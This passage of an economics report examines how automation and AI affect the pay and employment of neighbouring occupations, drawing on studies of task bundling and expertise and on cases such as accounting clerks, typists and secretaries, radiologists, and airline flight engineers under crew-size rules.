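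These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. An employer that raises pay to attract better clerks may then give them harder work. So Autor and Thompson also tried to predict each occupation's change in expertise from its tasks in 1977, before most computerization. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, classify the tasks as routine or not, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, against 17% of the new ones. For each occupation, they calculated how much average expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared.

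Relative pay rose in occupations that stood to gain expertise from losing routine work, and fell by a similar amount in those that stood to lose expertise. This helps explain why pay in routine occupations has not consistently fallen, even though computers took over so much of the work.

The employment results depended heavily on four occupations: telephone operators, two kinds of factory machine operator, and a group of office machine operators. The estimated effect of a predicted gain in expertise on employment was close to zero with them included, but ten times as large and clearly negative without them. Autor and Thompson argue for leaving them out because automation and imports nearly wiped them out, while the model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks machines cannot do. That is a reasonable limit on the model, but it also means dropping occupations because of what happened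 to them. Removing the four makes little difference in the simpler comparison with the changes that actually occurred, so the link between expertise and employment does not depend only on this choice.

The test also leaves out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because the language model classed all their 1977 tasks as routine, leaving none to score. It therefore provides no evidence on two of the occupations whose decline people cite most often.

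### Too few qualified clerks or enough bookkeeping

Autor and Thompson concede that saturated demand for bookkeeping could also explain the accounting clerks' decline. But their model assumes that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, so higher productivity always raises the occupation's share of total output. They chose this assumption because it favours workers, and they wanted to show that automation could lower experts' pay even then. The assumption suits that purpose but is a poor one for explaining the clerks' decline, because it rules out saturated demand.

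If firms needed less bookkeeping, both jobs and pay should have fallen, other things equal, but the clerks' pay rose. Saturated demand can still produce fewer jobs and higher average pay if employers let the least skilled clerks go first, even if no one gets a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who works in an occupation from changes in what it pays a given worker. They found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell how much each contributed.

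Their other estimates allow a rough check. If rising expertise caused all of the accounting clerks' 10% gain in relative pay, the clerks' tasks would have to have become about 0.6 standard deviations more expert, five times the average for clerical work. The employment estimate implies that such a rise would reduce their relative employment by about a quarter. But their share of all jobs fell by more than half, so even on generous assumptions something else accounts for much of the decline.

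There are two possible explanations, and both may be true. Firms may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted, just as Bessen found that households eventually had all the cloth they wanted. The clerks may also have lost many tasks, which in Autor and Thompson's estimates reduces employment whatever happens to the expertise the job requires. Data on how much bookkeeping firms bought, and at what price, would help separate these explanations, but most firms do the work in-house and never put a price on it.

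### Accountants and the spreadsheet

Computers changed the work of accountants and accounting clerks, two closely neighbouring occupations, at about the same time. VisiCalc, the first widely used spreadsheet program, went on sale in 1979. Changing one figure in a paper budget had meant recalculating every total that depended on it, which a spreadsheet did instantly.

Recalculating totals was a simple task for an accountant compared with deciding how to treat a transaction or whether a company's accounts are sound. The expertise model therefore predicts that accountants, like accounting clerks, would see their pay rise and their share of jobs fall. In the usual telling, however, the spreadsheet reduced the number of clerks and increased the number of accountants.

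If accountants' pay and share of jobs both rose, scarcer expertise cannot be the main reason, because by itself it moves pay and job share in opposite directions. An increase in the number of tasks accountants do would fit better. Once recalculation took almost no time, a manager could ask what would happen to profits if sales fell by 5%, or interest rates rose, or both, and somebody had to set up the question and interpret the answer. Elastic demand for financial advice would also fit. Accountants had other sources of work too. Finance grew quickly over these decades, and in 2002 Congress required extensive new checks on the accounts of listed companies.

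Official counts may exaggerate both the fall in clerks and the rise in accountants, because coders can reclassify a clerk as an accountant once software has taken over the bookkeeping. Adding the two occupations together avoids this problem, because reclassifying someone from one to the other doesn't change the total.

But reclassification is unlikely to explain the clerks' rising pay. The clerks whom coders reclassified would mostly have been the best paid, so removing them would lower the average pay of the rest.

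### First tests on AI

Autor and Thompson expect AI to make some people's expertise more valuable and other people's less valuable, while opening some exclusive occupations to workers with less training. Economists have begun to look for these effects in data from November 2022 onward, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The most direct test comes from Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, and Daniel Carey. They analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks. Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled tasks and fell where it could do the specialised ones. The researchers give the example of a human resources specialist who gains by handing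 the paperwork to AI and concentrating on difficult cases, and of junior software engineers, who lose.

In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink explained that the comparison is between jobs with equal numbers of exposed tasks. It is therefore a close test of the claim that the kind of task matters as well as the number, and on pay it supports Autor and Thompson. But Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe the pay gain from exposed low-skill tasks as slight over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

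Job postings are much less informative about the employment side of the model. They count vacancies, so they cannot show whether less-trained people are entering an occupation. Advertised pay can also rise because employers stop advertising for juniors, even if no individual job pays more.

Firms may have cut hiring before AI could do much of the work. King's College London reports that postings fell further in countries with stricter employment protection, and suggests that firms there were reluctant to hire people they might later struggle to dismiss. Klein Teeselink similarly told Singh that the drop in hiring in his separate UK study could simply reflect uncertainty. If so, the 6.1% reflects what employers expected more than which tasks AI had taken over.

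Other things also changed after 2022. Steele and Cruz cite research on four English-speaking countries in which remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. The two effects are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. A general fall in junior hiring would probably affect postings more than the pay gap between two equally exposed jobs, so the pay result is more reliable.

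The model also predicts that where AI takes over expert tasks, pay falls and employment rises. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found only the drop in pay. In US employer data, pay fell by 4.9% and starting pay by about 11% in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure, relative to those at the 10th. Employment showed no detectable change. This is weak evidence against the model, because the comparison ranks occupations by total exposure, which combines those that lose expert tasks with those that lose simple ones. The employer survey also pools three years of responses, and newcomers need time to enter an occupation.

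Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, question a different assumption of the model, that everyone in an occupation does the same work equally well. They built their own model, in which workers specialise, and applied it to automation by language models. In highly exposed office and administrative jobs, workers who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while colleagues better at dealing with customers and coordinating stay and earn more. On this account, an occupation contains both winners and losers, and its average pay depends partly on who leaves.

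## Whether the automated task can be split from the job

The expertise model assumes that a worker still has to do all the tasks in the job that machines don't do. But an employer that automates one task may be able to give the remaining tasks to someone else, or may find that the tasks work only if one person does them all. Neighbouring occupations can differ in this even when a machine can do the same share of their work.

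### What it costs to split a job

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can keep both tasks in the job and give the worker AI as a tool, or let AI do its task alone and pay the worker only for the other. If the tasks are cheap to separate, the job is a "weak bundle" and the task AI can do leaves the job. If they are expensive to separate, the job is a "strong bundle", and the worker keeps both tasks and does them better or faster.

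In *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, the London School of Economics economist Luis Garicano identifies three sources of the cost of splitting a task from a job. The first is context. A customer may call about a routine bug that turns out to involve a much harder account problem, and whoever takes over the call must first find out what has already happened. A manager at a Hangzhou customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years told Yanhui Wu that constantly switching between AI and people would cost too much. The second source is that doing one task can make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan more accurately after reviewing the patient's records. The third is responsibility. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to tell whose mistake caused a loss, so banks, regulators and clients want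 one person to answer for all of it.

If these were the only costs, employers would put every task in one job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, assumes that a job's most expert task sets its wage, so an employer that gives an expert simple tasks pays expert rates for them. Employers weigh this extra pay against the time a second worker would need to reconstruct what the first did.

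An invented example shows how the time lost by splitting a job can lead to different outcomes for two equally exposed occupations. In both, a case takes ten hours, four for gathering information and six for giving advice. AI can do the gathering, so exposure is 40% in each. If workers use AI as a tool, it halves the time they spend gathering. If AI gathers the information alone, the adviser must spend time learning what it found. This takes half an hour in the first occupation, where the information fits a standard form, and three hours in the second, where it doesn't. The example assumes that labour is the only cost and that customers get the full saving.

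| | Weak bundle | Strong bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per case if AI assists | 8 | 8 |
| Hours per case if AI gathers alone | 6.5 | 9 |
| Cheaper choice | Split the job | Keep it whole |
| Extra cases needed to keep all the work | 54% | 25% |
| Change in hours worked, demand elasticity 0.5 | −19% | −11% |
| Change in hours worked, demand elasticity 1.5 | +24% | +12% |

The weak bundle loses more work than the strong one when demand is inelastic, the condition Garicano and his co-authors attach to their result. It gains more when demand is elastic, because splitting the job makes the service cheaper. So a strong bundle reduces the effect of automation on employment in both directions. The example also treats AI as free. If the AI's owner charges for the finished information, some of what the customer pays goes to the owner instead of the adviser.

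The theory is harder to apply to real occupations, because official statistics don't measure how hard it would be to split a job. In his examples, Garicano mostly infers this from what happened. Employment at US travel agencies has fallen more than 60% from its peak around 2000, and he argues that booking was easy to separate from the rest of the job. The agents who remain plan expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But the expertise model predicts the same pattern of fewer jobs and higher pay when an occupation loses its simple tasks. Airlines also stopped paying most agents commission around the same time, which would have reduced employment even if customers had kept booking in person.

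He also considers accountants' work a strong bundle and bookkeeping clerks' work a weak one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that the number of accountants will grow 5% by 2034 and the number of clerks will fall 6%. One reason he gives for the strength of the accountant's bundle is that she signs audits that banks and regulators rely on, but that role depends on law as well as on how her tasks fit together.

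### Weak links and freed time

Splitting costs explain why a worker might keep a task that AI can do, and a related argument explains why losing a task might make the worker more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer used the name "O-ring" for production in which one bad step ruins the whole product, after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so a task done badly reduces the value of all the others.

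Suppose a job has five tasks, the worker has ten hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The job's value is the product of the five qualities, so two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did, the worker has two and a half hours for each of the other four, and the value rises to 2 × 2.5⁴, or about 78. Even a machine half as good would raise it to about 39.

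Each task a firm automates makes the next one harder to automate, because the worker does the remaining tasks better. Automating the first task is worthwhile if the machine's quality is above 0.8, but the threshold rises to about 1.1 for the second, 1.5 for the third and 2.5 for the fourth. For the last task the machine would need a quality of 10, the same as a person who spends the whole day on it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines do some of their tasks, and that exposure indices overstate job losses if they just add up the exposed tasks. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once, so change can come in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly.

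The result depends on whether more time improves the remaining work. If each task takes two hours and a third would not improve it, the worker in the example finishes in eight hours, and the employer can assign more cases or hire fewer people. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, acknowledges in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers who no longer review documents might spend more time on strategy, or there might just be less legal work and fewer lawyers. He adds that if machines come close to doing the whole job, pay becomes harder to predict, because the employer has a better alternative to the worker.

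### Chains of neighbouring steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) start from the order in which people do the work. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only one of these steps, the data scientist has to check the result. If it does several in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, the data scientist only has to check the last result.

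Because one check covers the whole chain, AI can end up doing a step that a person would do faster in isolation. Suppose a check takes an hour and the data scientist reruns the request whenever it fails. AI succeeds 90% of the time at fetching data and at drafting the report, but only half the time at building the analysis, which takes a person one hour. On its own, the analysis is faster by hand, since AI would need two checks on average. But doing it by hand breaks the chain, so fetching and drafting need separate checks and the three steps take about 1.1 + 1 + 1.1 = 3.2 hours. If AI does all three, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 40.5% of the time, so the work takes 1/0.405, or about 2.5 hours, on average. The data scientist would take the analysis back only if AI's success rate on it fell below about 38%.

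Two occupations can have the same exposed share and gain very different amounts from AI, depending on whether their exposed steps come one after another or are scattered among meetings and phone calls. The example relies on the assumption, which Demirer and colleagues also make, that checking the result of a long chain takes no more effort than checking one step. That may be true of a program that either runs or fails, but a polished report can hide a data error that someone would have noticed immediately in the original table.

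In their model, closely connected tasks don't always protect workers. A hand-off between a person and a machine is costly, but it can be avoided if the person keeps both tasks, as in a strong bundle, or if the machine takes both. Which is cheaper depends on how reliable the machine is, so a job that stays whole with today's AI could lose several tasks at once when a better AI model arrives. Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because AI reduces the skill that a broad job requires but can also make it cheaper to divide the work among several people.

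The researchers tested the chain model against records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's AI models and published ratings of which tasks AI can do. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model arrange them. They also used business processes that practitioners had documented in order. In both datasets, steps done with AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. A similar step was more likely to go to AI when AI also did the neighbouring steps in the workflow. Where the steps AI could do were more scattered, people used AI for a smaller share of the work, even when AI could do the same amount overall. These results support the chain model as an account of how people use AI, but they don't show what happened to anyone's job or pay.

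### When exposure falls on a few tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied US firms between 2010 and 2023 and compared the average exposure of an occupation's tasks with how concentrated that exposure was. If two occupations have ten tasks each, and AI does two tasks completely in one and a fifth of every task in the other, average exposure is 20% in both, but workers in the first can move their time to the other eight tasks. Hampole and colleagues contrast software that files expense reports, which frees people for other work, with a customer service chatbot, which affects nearly everything an agent does.

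To find out what each firm used AI for, the researchers searched résumés for employees who built AI applications, had a language model extract what those applications did, and matched the descriptions to O\*NET tasks. Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so they also used a source of variation that had little to do with a firm's prospects. Some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for them to adopt.

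An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while an equal increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. If both increased by one standard deviation, the occupation's share would therefore fall by about 7%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining loss in exposed occupations across the economy.

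Hampole and colleagues provide the best available evidence that the arrangement of exposed tasks matters as well as their number. Their results fit both the O-ring argument and the strong bundle, but can't distinguish between them because they observe employment and not how workers spent the time they saved. Their data also end in 2023, so they mostly cover older kinds of AI, which usually did one narrow thing. With a general-purpose model that can help with most of an office job, exposure would be less concentrated in a few tasks, so the offsetting gain would be smaller.

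### Typists and secretaries

In the early 1980s many offices employed both typists, who turned drafts and dictation into clean pages, and secretaries, who typed but also answered the phone, kept the diary, filed papers and dealt with visitors. Word processors, and then personal computers, reached both occupations at about the same time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbooks, the US had about 2.8 million secretaries and about one million typists in 1984. By 2016 there were about 4 million secretaries and administrative assistants, but only about 75,000 word processors and typists.

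In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) use typists and secretaries to show why occupational lists need to be detailed. To study what happens to people whose occupation shrinks, they matched the US handbooks to Swedish census codes and followed about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by more than a quarter by 2016. A broader list would have grouped typists with secretaries, whose numbers were growing.

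Across all the declining occupations, workers earned about 5% less between 1986 and 2013 than similar people in other occupations, and about 2% less than people in similar occupations and industries. Workers who had started in the bottom third of their occupation's pay lost much more, 8% to 11%. By 2013 only about 29% of all the workers were still in their 1985 occupation, and those who had started in a declining one were 14 percentage points less likely to have stayed, before adjusting for other differences. So typists' incomes did not, on average, collapse along with their numbers, although Sweden's strong unions and public retraining may have limited the losses. Edin and colleagues found similarly small average losses in the United States, but those estimates are less precise.

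A typist received a draft from someone else and returned a finished page, so the typing was already separate from other tasks. A secretary's typing was mixed with work that required knowing the manager's affairs, such as deciding which caller to put through, which letter to answer that day and which meeting could move. When typing took less time, secretaries had other work to do. According to the Bureau's handbook for 2000, they were training new staff, researching on the internet and taking over duties that managers and professionals used to do.

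Word processors still needed someone to type, but they mainly removed the retyping that every correction had required, and they made the remaining typing easy enough for secretaries and managers to do their own. In Gans's terms, splitting typing from writing no longer brought much benefit for its cost, so offices put the two back together. His model allows a firm to protect a broad job while eliminating the less expert one beside it, which describes what happened to typists better than a machine taking over a task does.

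Exposure alone would also have predicted much of this divergence. Typing was nearly all of a typist's job but only part of a secretary's, so comparing the two doesn't show that equally exposed occupations can fare differently. Some of the growth in secretaries may also come from how officials counted them. The 1984 figure covers secretaries, while the 2016 figure also includes administrative assistants, a title that spread over those decades. The Bureau's household survey found about a third fewer secretaries in 2000 than in 1983, perhaps because it counted many people with the newer title in other categories. A typist who began answering the phone could also have been reclassified as a secretary without taking a new job.

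Even on the handbook figures, the number of secretaries grew only about as fast as total US employment between 1984 and 2016. It reached about 4.3 million in 2008, then fell to 4 million by 2016 and about 3.5 million in the early 2020s. By then managers could keep their own calendars, book their own travel and answer their own email, so software covered most of the tasks that had kept the job from being split up. The 2008 recession also led firms to cut support staff. The decline was uneven, and the Bureau kept projecting growth for medical secretaries while it expected fewer legal and executive ones. Since all three do similar office work, the growth of health care probably explains that difference better than bundling does.

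### Radiologists

Radiologists are the usual example of an occupation that AI was expected to replace but hasn't. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. The next year researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

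Demand for radiologists rose anyway. In 2025 US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest on record. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48% more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation. By one estimate from 2024, fewer than half of radiologists (48%) used any AI, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of respondents who had started using it for radiology reported a high degree of success. High pay and unfilled posts may also reflect a shortage of doctors, since training places limit entry to the specialty.

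The bundling explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors, taught and changed how technicians carried out scans. If AI took over all of the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 56% more of this other work to keep every radiologist busy. A reader pointed out in a comment under the article that the study's hours include meals, teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do. If a typical radiologist spends half the day reading images, the other work would have to double.

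An increase of that size has happened before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose 60%. Digital images made scans faster to get, but scanners were also improving, so we can't credit the whole increase to radiologists' productivity.

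Bundling is probably not the main thing protecting radiologists. US hospitals have long sent scans to radiologists who work remotely and never meet the patient, especially at night. Hospitals can therefore split reading from the rest of the job at a reasonable cost when another doctor does the reading. They have lacked a machine that could do all of the reading and permission to use one. Most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply their training data. Models that handle many conditions would remove part of that obstacle.

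Regulation and insurance can also prevent a hospital from splitting the job. The FDA clears most of these tools only to assist a doctor who reads the scan and signs the report, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has approved. One exception is IDx-DR, a program that the FDA allows to screen adults for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Its maker covers the clinic against losses from its errors. The program works only with good photographs of patients who have no earlier diagnosis, so the task is narrow enough to separate from the rest of an eye doctor's work.

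Payment rules affected how much radiologists used software, without changing who did the reading. From 2001 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, paid radiologists $7 more for a mammogram read with computer assistance, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. High adoption of an AI tool is therefore weak evidence that it works well or could replace the person using it.

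### New bundles in freelance work

If AI makes tasks easier or harder to separate, employers should start to combine them differently. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, looked for this on Upwork, a marketplace where clients post projects for freelancers. They work at OpenAI and Upwork, both of which have an interest in showing that AI creates work. They grouped more than 3,000 activities into about 400 standard tasks, then had a language model identify postings that asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. For each pair of tasks that appeared together in a posting, they checked how many postings had combined that pair before generative AI.

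| | AI-related postings | Other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| Share of task pairs that were uncommon before generative AI | 8.4% | 2.4% |

AI-related projects were about 5% broader than other projects, but they were more than three times as likely to combine tasks that clients had rarely bought together (pairs found in fewer than 200 earlier postings), such as AI-generated video and motion graphics. The pattern held among projects with the same number of tasks in the same category and month. Among projects with two or three tasks, the task pairs in AI-related work had previously been about 40% less common than those in other projects.

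Clients also offered more money for AI-related projects. Their fixed budgets were 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The higher budgets therefore seem to reflect larger projects more than higher hourly pay.

Chin and colleagues call these results descriptive. They compared AI-related projects with other projects, which is weaker than a before-and-after test and doesn't show that a client who once bought one bundle now buys another. The measure of uncommon pairs also favours the result, because two tasks that were each rare before generative AI would seldom have appeared in the same posting, whether or not AI made them easier to combine. Most of the uncommon pairs in AI-related work included at least one AI task. Pairs of traditional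 tasks were much less likely to be uncommon, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI has broadly recombined traditional work.

A posting also lists only what a client asks for. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, found new combinations of tasks too, but left them out of its main results because tasks that appear together in an advertisement may reflect stock phrases rather than a reorganised job. That is less likely for freelance projects on Upwork, because clients paid for the extra hours.

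A bigger limitation is that Upwork sells work that someone has already separated from a job. If a client can describe a task in a posting, it is probably easy to split off. Upwork data are therefore better evidence about weak bundles than about the strong ones that Garicano expects to survive, and results varied even among the weak ones. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall, while the share for video and animation later rose to about a third above its early 2023 level. Writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations, and video and animation about 1%. Clients could paste a finished article straight from a chatbot, but a finished video still took editing and specialist software. Of 63 categories, 43 followed the same pattern, losing share where people used ChatGPT heavily or gaining it where they didn't.

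## Rules on who must do the work

A rule can keep a person in a job even when a machine could do the work and the employer could easily separate it from the job's other tasks. This is partly true of radiologists, whose signature regulators and insurers often require. Rules also change for reasons that have little to do with the technology, such as a strike, an election or a shortage of staff. Two neighbouring occupations can therefore fare differently because the law requires only one of them.

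### Four kinds of rule

Licences limit who may do a job. Minimum staffing rules set how many people must be present during the work. Rules on legal validity determine who must certify a document for it to count, for example as the official record of a trial. In union agreements, employers promise to keep certain people on certain work.

These rules differ in how they affect the choice between a person and a machine. Suppose a person who earns $40 an hour takes an hour to make a record, and software can make the same record for $2. A person needs 15 minutes to check the software's version.

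| Rule | Cheapest lawful way to make the record | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Software alone | $2 |
| Licence that restricts people but not machines, and raises pay to $60 | Software alone | $2 |
| A person must check and certify the record | Software drafts, person checks | $12 |
| A person must be present for the whole hour | Person alone | $40 |
| Union contract reserves the work for people | Person alone, until the contract ends | $40 |

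A licence can speed up automation if it restricts only people. In the example, it raises the employer's saving from $38 to $58 a record. It protects the worker only if the law also stops machines from doing the task.

A certification rule protects the occupation, but three-quarters of its hours still disappear. A staffing rule removes the employer's reason to automate, because the person must be present and paid anyway. But if regulators lower the required number of workers, those beyond the new minimum become unnecessary at once. A union contract has the same effect as a staffing rule, but it binds only one employer, whose competitors may be free to use the software.

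### What the flight engineer did

Airliners of the 1950s and 1960s often carried a flight engineer, who sat sideways behind the two pilots at a separate panel. According to *Plumbers in the Sky* (Lothrop, 2015), flight engineers ran the hydraulic, fuel, electrical, pressurisation and air conditioning systems. They also did mechanical work on the ground. *The Making of a Flight Engineer* (Aircraft Engine Historical Society), a first-hand account by an engineer at National Airlines, describes changing a main wheel tyre, starting engines by hand and replacing radio parts.

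*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the flight engineer's job to the 1930s, when Pan American began carrying mechanics to repair aircraft at remote stations. After a series of accidents in the 1940s, US regulators held hearings on whether large aircraft needed a third crew member. The pilots' and engineers' unions wanted one, but most airlines and manufacturers did not. The airlines said that engineers' old duties had disappeared on domestic routes.

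In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board sided with the unions and required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. The Douglas DC-6 had entered service the year before with a cockpit designed for two, so the rule created jobs its maker had not planned for. Weight was also a crude measure of the crew's workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test and certified the DC-9 jet for two pilots that same year.

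Pilots and engineers also competed for the third seat. In 1961 the National Mediation Board, which handles airline labour disputes, settled one case in the pilots' favour. At National, someone hired as a flight engineer stayed one, but some other airlines started new pilots at the engineer's panel and later promoted them to copilot and captain. Losing the seat therefore ended some careers but removed only the first step of others.

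### One aircraft, two crew sizes

The Boeing 737 is an unusually good test of what union agreements can do. The FAA certified it for two pilots in 1967, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted three crew members, and the number varied by airline.

| Airline | Crew on the 737 |
|---|---|
| United | Three, after an arbitration ruling in 1970 |
| Aloha | Two, after an arbitration ruling in 1971 |
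| Wien | Three, after an arbitration ruling in 1973; two after a strike and a settlement in 1979 |
| Frontier | Three, until its pilots accepted two in 1976 |

All four airlines flew the same type of aircraft under the same federal certificate, so neither the technology nor the law can explain why some carried a third crew member. But their routes differed, and Aloha's arbitrator allowed a crew of two because the airline flew in good weather and light traffic. He endorsed crews of three for other US airlines. United kept its third crew member until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

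The union's own history is slightly different. Freeze writes in *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article for ALPA's magazine, that Boeing required three people in the cockpit of the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. But the FAA's certificate required only two, and labour contracts kept the third.

### The task force of July 1981

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with more automation, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association objected, and President Reagan agreed to appoint a task force as part of a deal that averted a pilots' walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, led the task force, which also had one member from NASA and one from the Air Force. It had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the new jets.

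Earlier DC-9s already flew with two pilots, so the bigger question was crew size on the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development. Boeing planned for computers to operate and monitor the systems on the engineer's panel and show their status on screens in front of the pilots. It argued that automatic monitoring would be more reliable than a third person. The unions replied that much of the engineer's work would pass to the pilots, who would have less information about the systems than an engineer's panel provided.

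The unions also argued that a third person could look out for other aircraft, take over tasks at busy moments and help if a pilot fell ill. The manufacturers and many airlines answered that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others.

McLucas and colleagues first compared accident records. They collected records of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had linked 74 of these accidents to the crew.

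| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first gap was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which have little to do with crew size. For crew-related accidents, aircraft with three crew look safer per hour but less safe per departure, because they flew longer trips. The task force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports.

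Some other evidence favoured three-person crews. In voluntary reports to NASA, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. In near-collisions that three-person crews reported and noticed in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about the share expected if all three looked equally hard, and it doesn't show that the pilots would have missed the aircraft. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and many did not state the crew size.

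The FAA had found that ten design changes on the DC-9-80 reduced the pilots' workload, nine of them by removing a task completely. The manufacturer had counted only the tasks an observer could see, and admitted that this left out mental effort. The task force accepted this method as the best available but recommended improving it before the FAA certified the 757 and 767. It also thought airlines should keep distractions out of the cockpit, which would help crews of any size.

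The task force concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. It thought the same could be true of the 757, 767 and A310, subject to certification. It also saw no reason for large aircraft to need more than two, provided very long flights carried relief crews.

The task force found the two safety records statistically indistinguishable, which does not fully support its conclusion that two-person crews were "at least as safe". With only 74 crew-related accidents, it could not rule out a modest difference. But two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures by then, so a large difference would probably have shown up.

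The finding removed the unions' main argument. Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the 757, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member, and Boeing had planned to equip the first 767s for three, but two-person crews became the standard on both aircraft. Congress had also deregulated the airlines in 1978, which exposed airlines with three-person crews to more competition from those with two. Cost pressure alone might have ended the third crew member's job somewhat later.

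### Counting pilots and engineers

Official statistics count airline pilots and flight engineers together, which makes the engineers harder to follow than the pilots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Aviation Day 2025* (2025) gives 99,300 airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers in May 2024. The Bureau's occupational handbook put the same group at about 84,000 in 2004. Few passenger aircraft still had engineers by 2004, so nearly all the growth since must be in pilots.

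Tests for new certificates show the difference between the two occupations more clearly. The FAA's *CY2025 AKT Volume Report* lists 9,972 written tests in 2025 for the certificate that airline captains and copilots need on multi-engine aircraft, and six for flight engineers on piston aircraft. The second figure excludes engineers on old jets, but the gap is so large that including them would probably not matter.

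Counts of people who hold certificates are less useful. FAA's *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* counts people as active if they have a certificate and a valid medical, whether or not they work in the job. A captain who started at an engineer's panel in 1980 could still count as an active flight engineer decades later. Even so, Flying Magazine's *Pilot Population Dashboard 2025* lists flight engineers among the shrinking categories. The total of 887,519 active pilots in 2025 is also a poor guide to airline jobs, because 370,286 of them were students, according to AVweb's *FAA Pilot Population Climbs Again In 2025*.

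Growth in air travel alone does not explain why pilots fared better than flight engineers, because both worked on the same flights and growth would have added jobs for both. US airlines carried 152 million passengers in 1968, according to the Labor Department's Manpower Administration, and close to a billion in 2024 (about 2.7 million a day), or about 6.5 times as many. If an airline with 100 crews of two pilots and one engineer drops the engineer and doubles its flights, it needs 400 pilots instead of 200, and no engineers.

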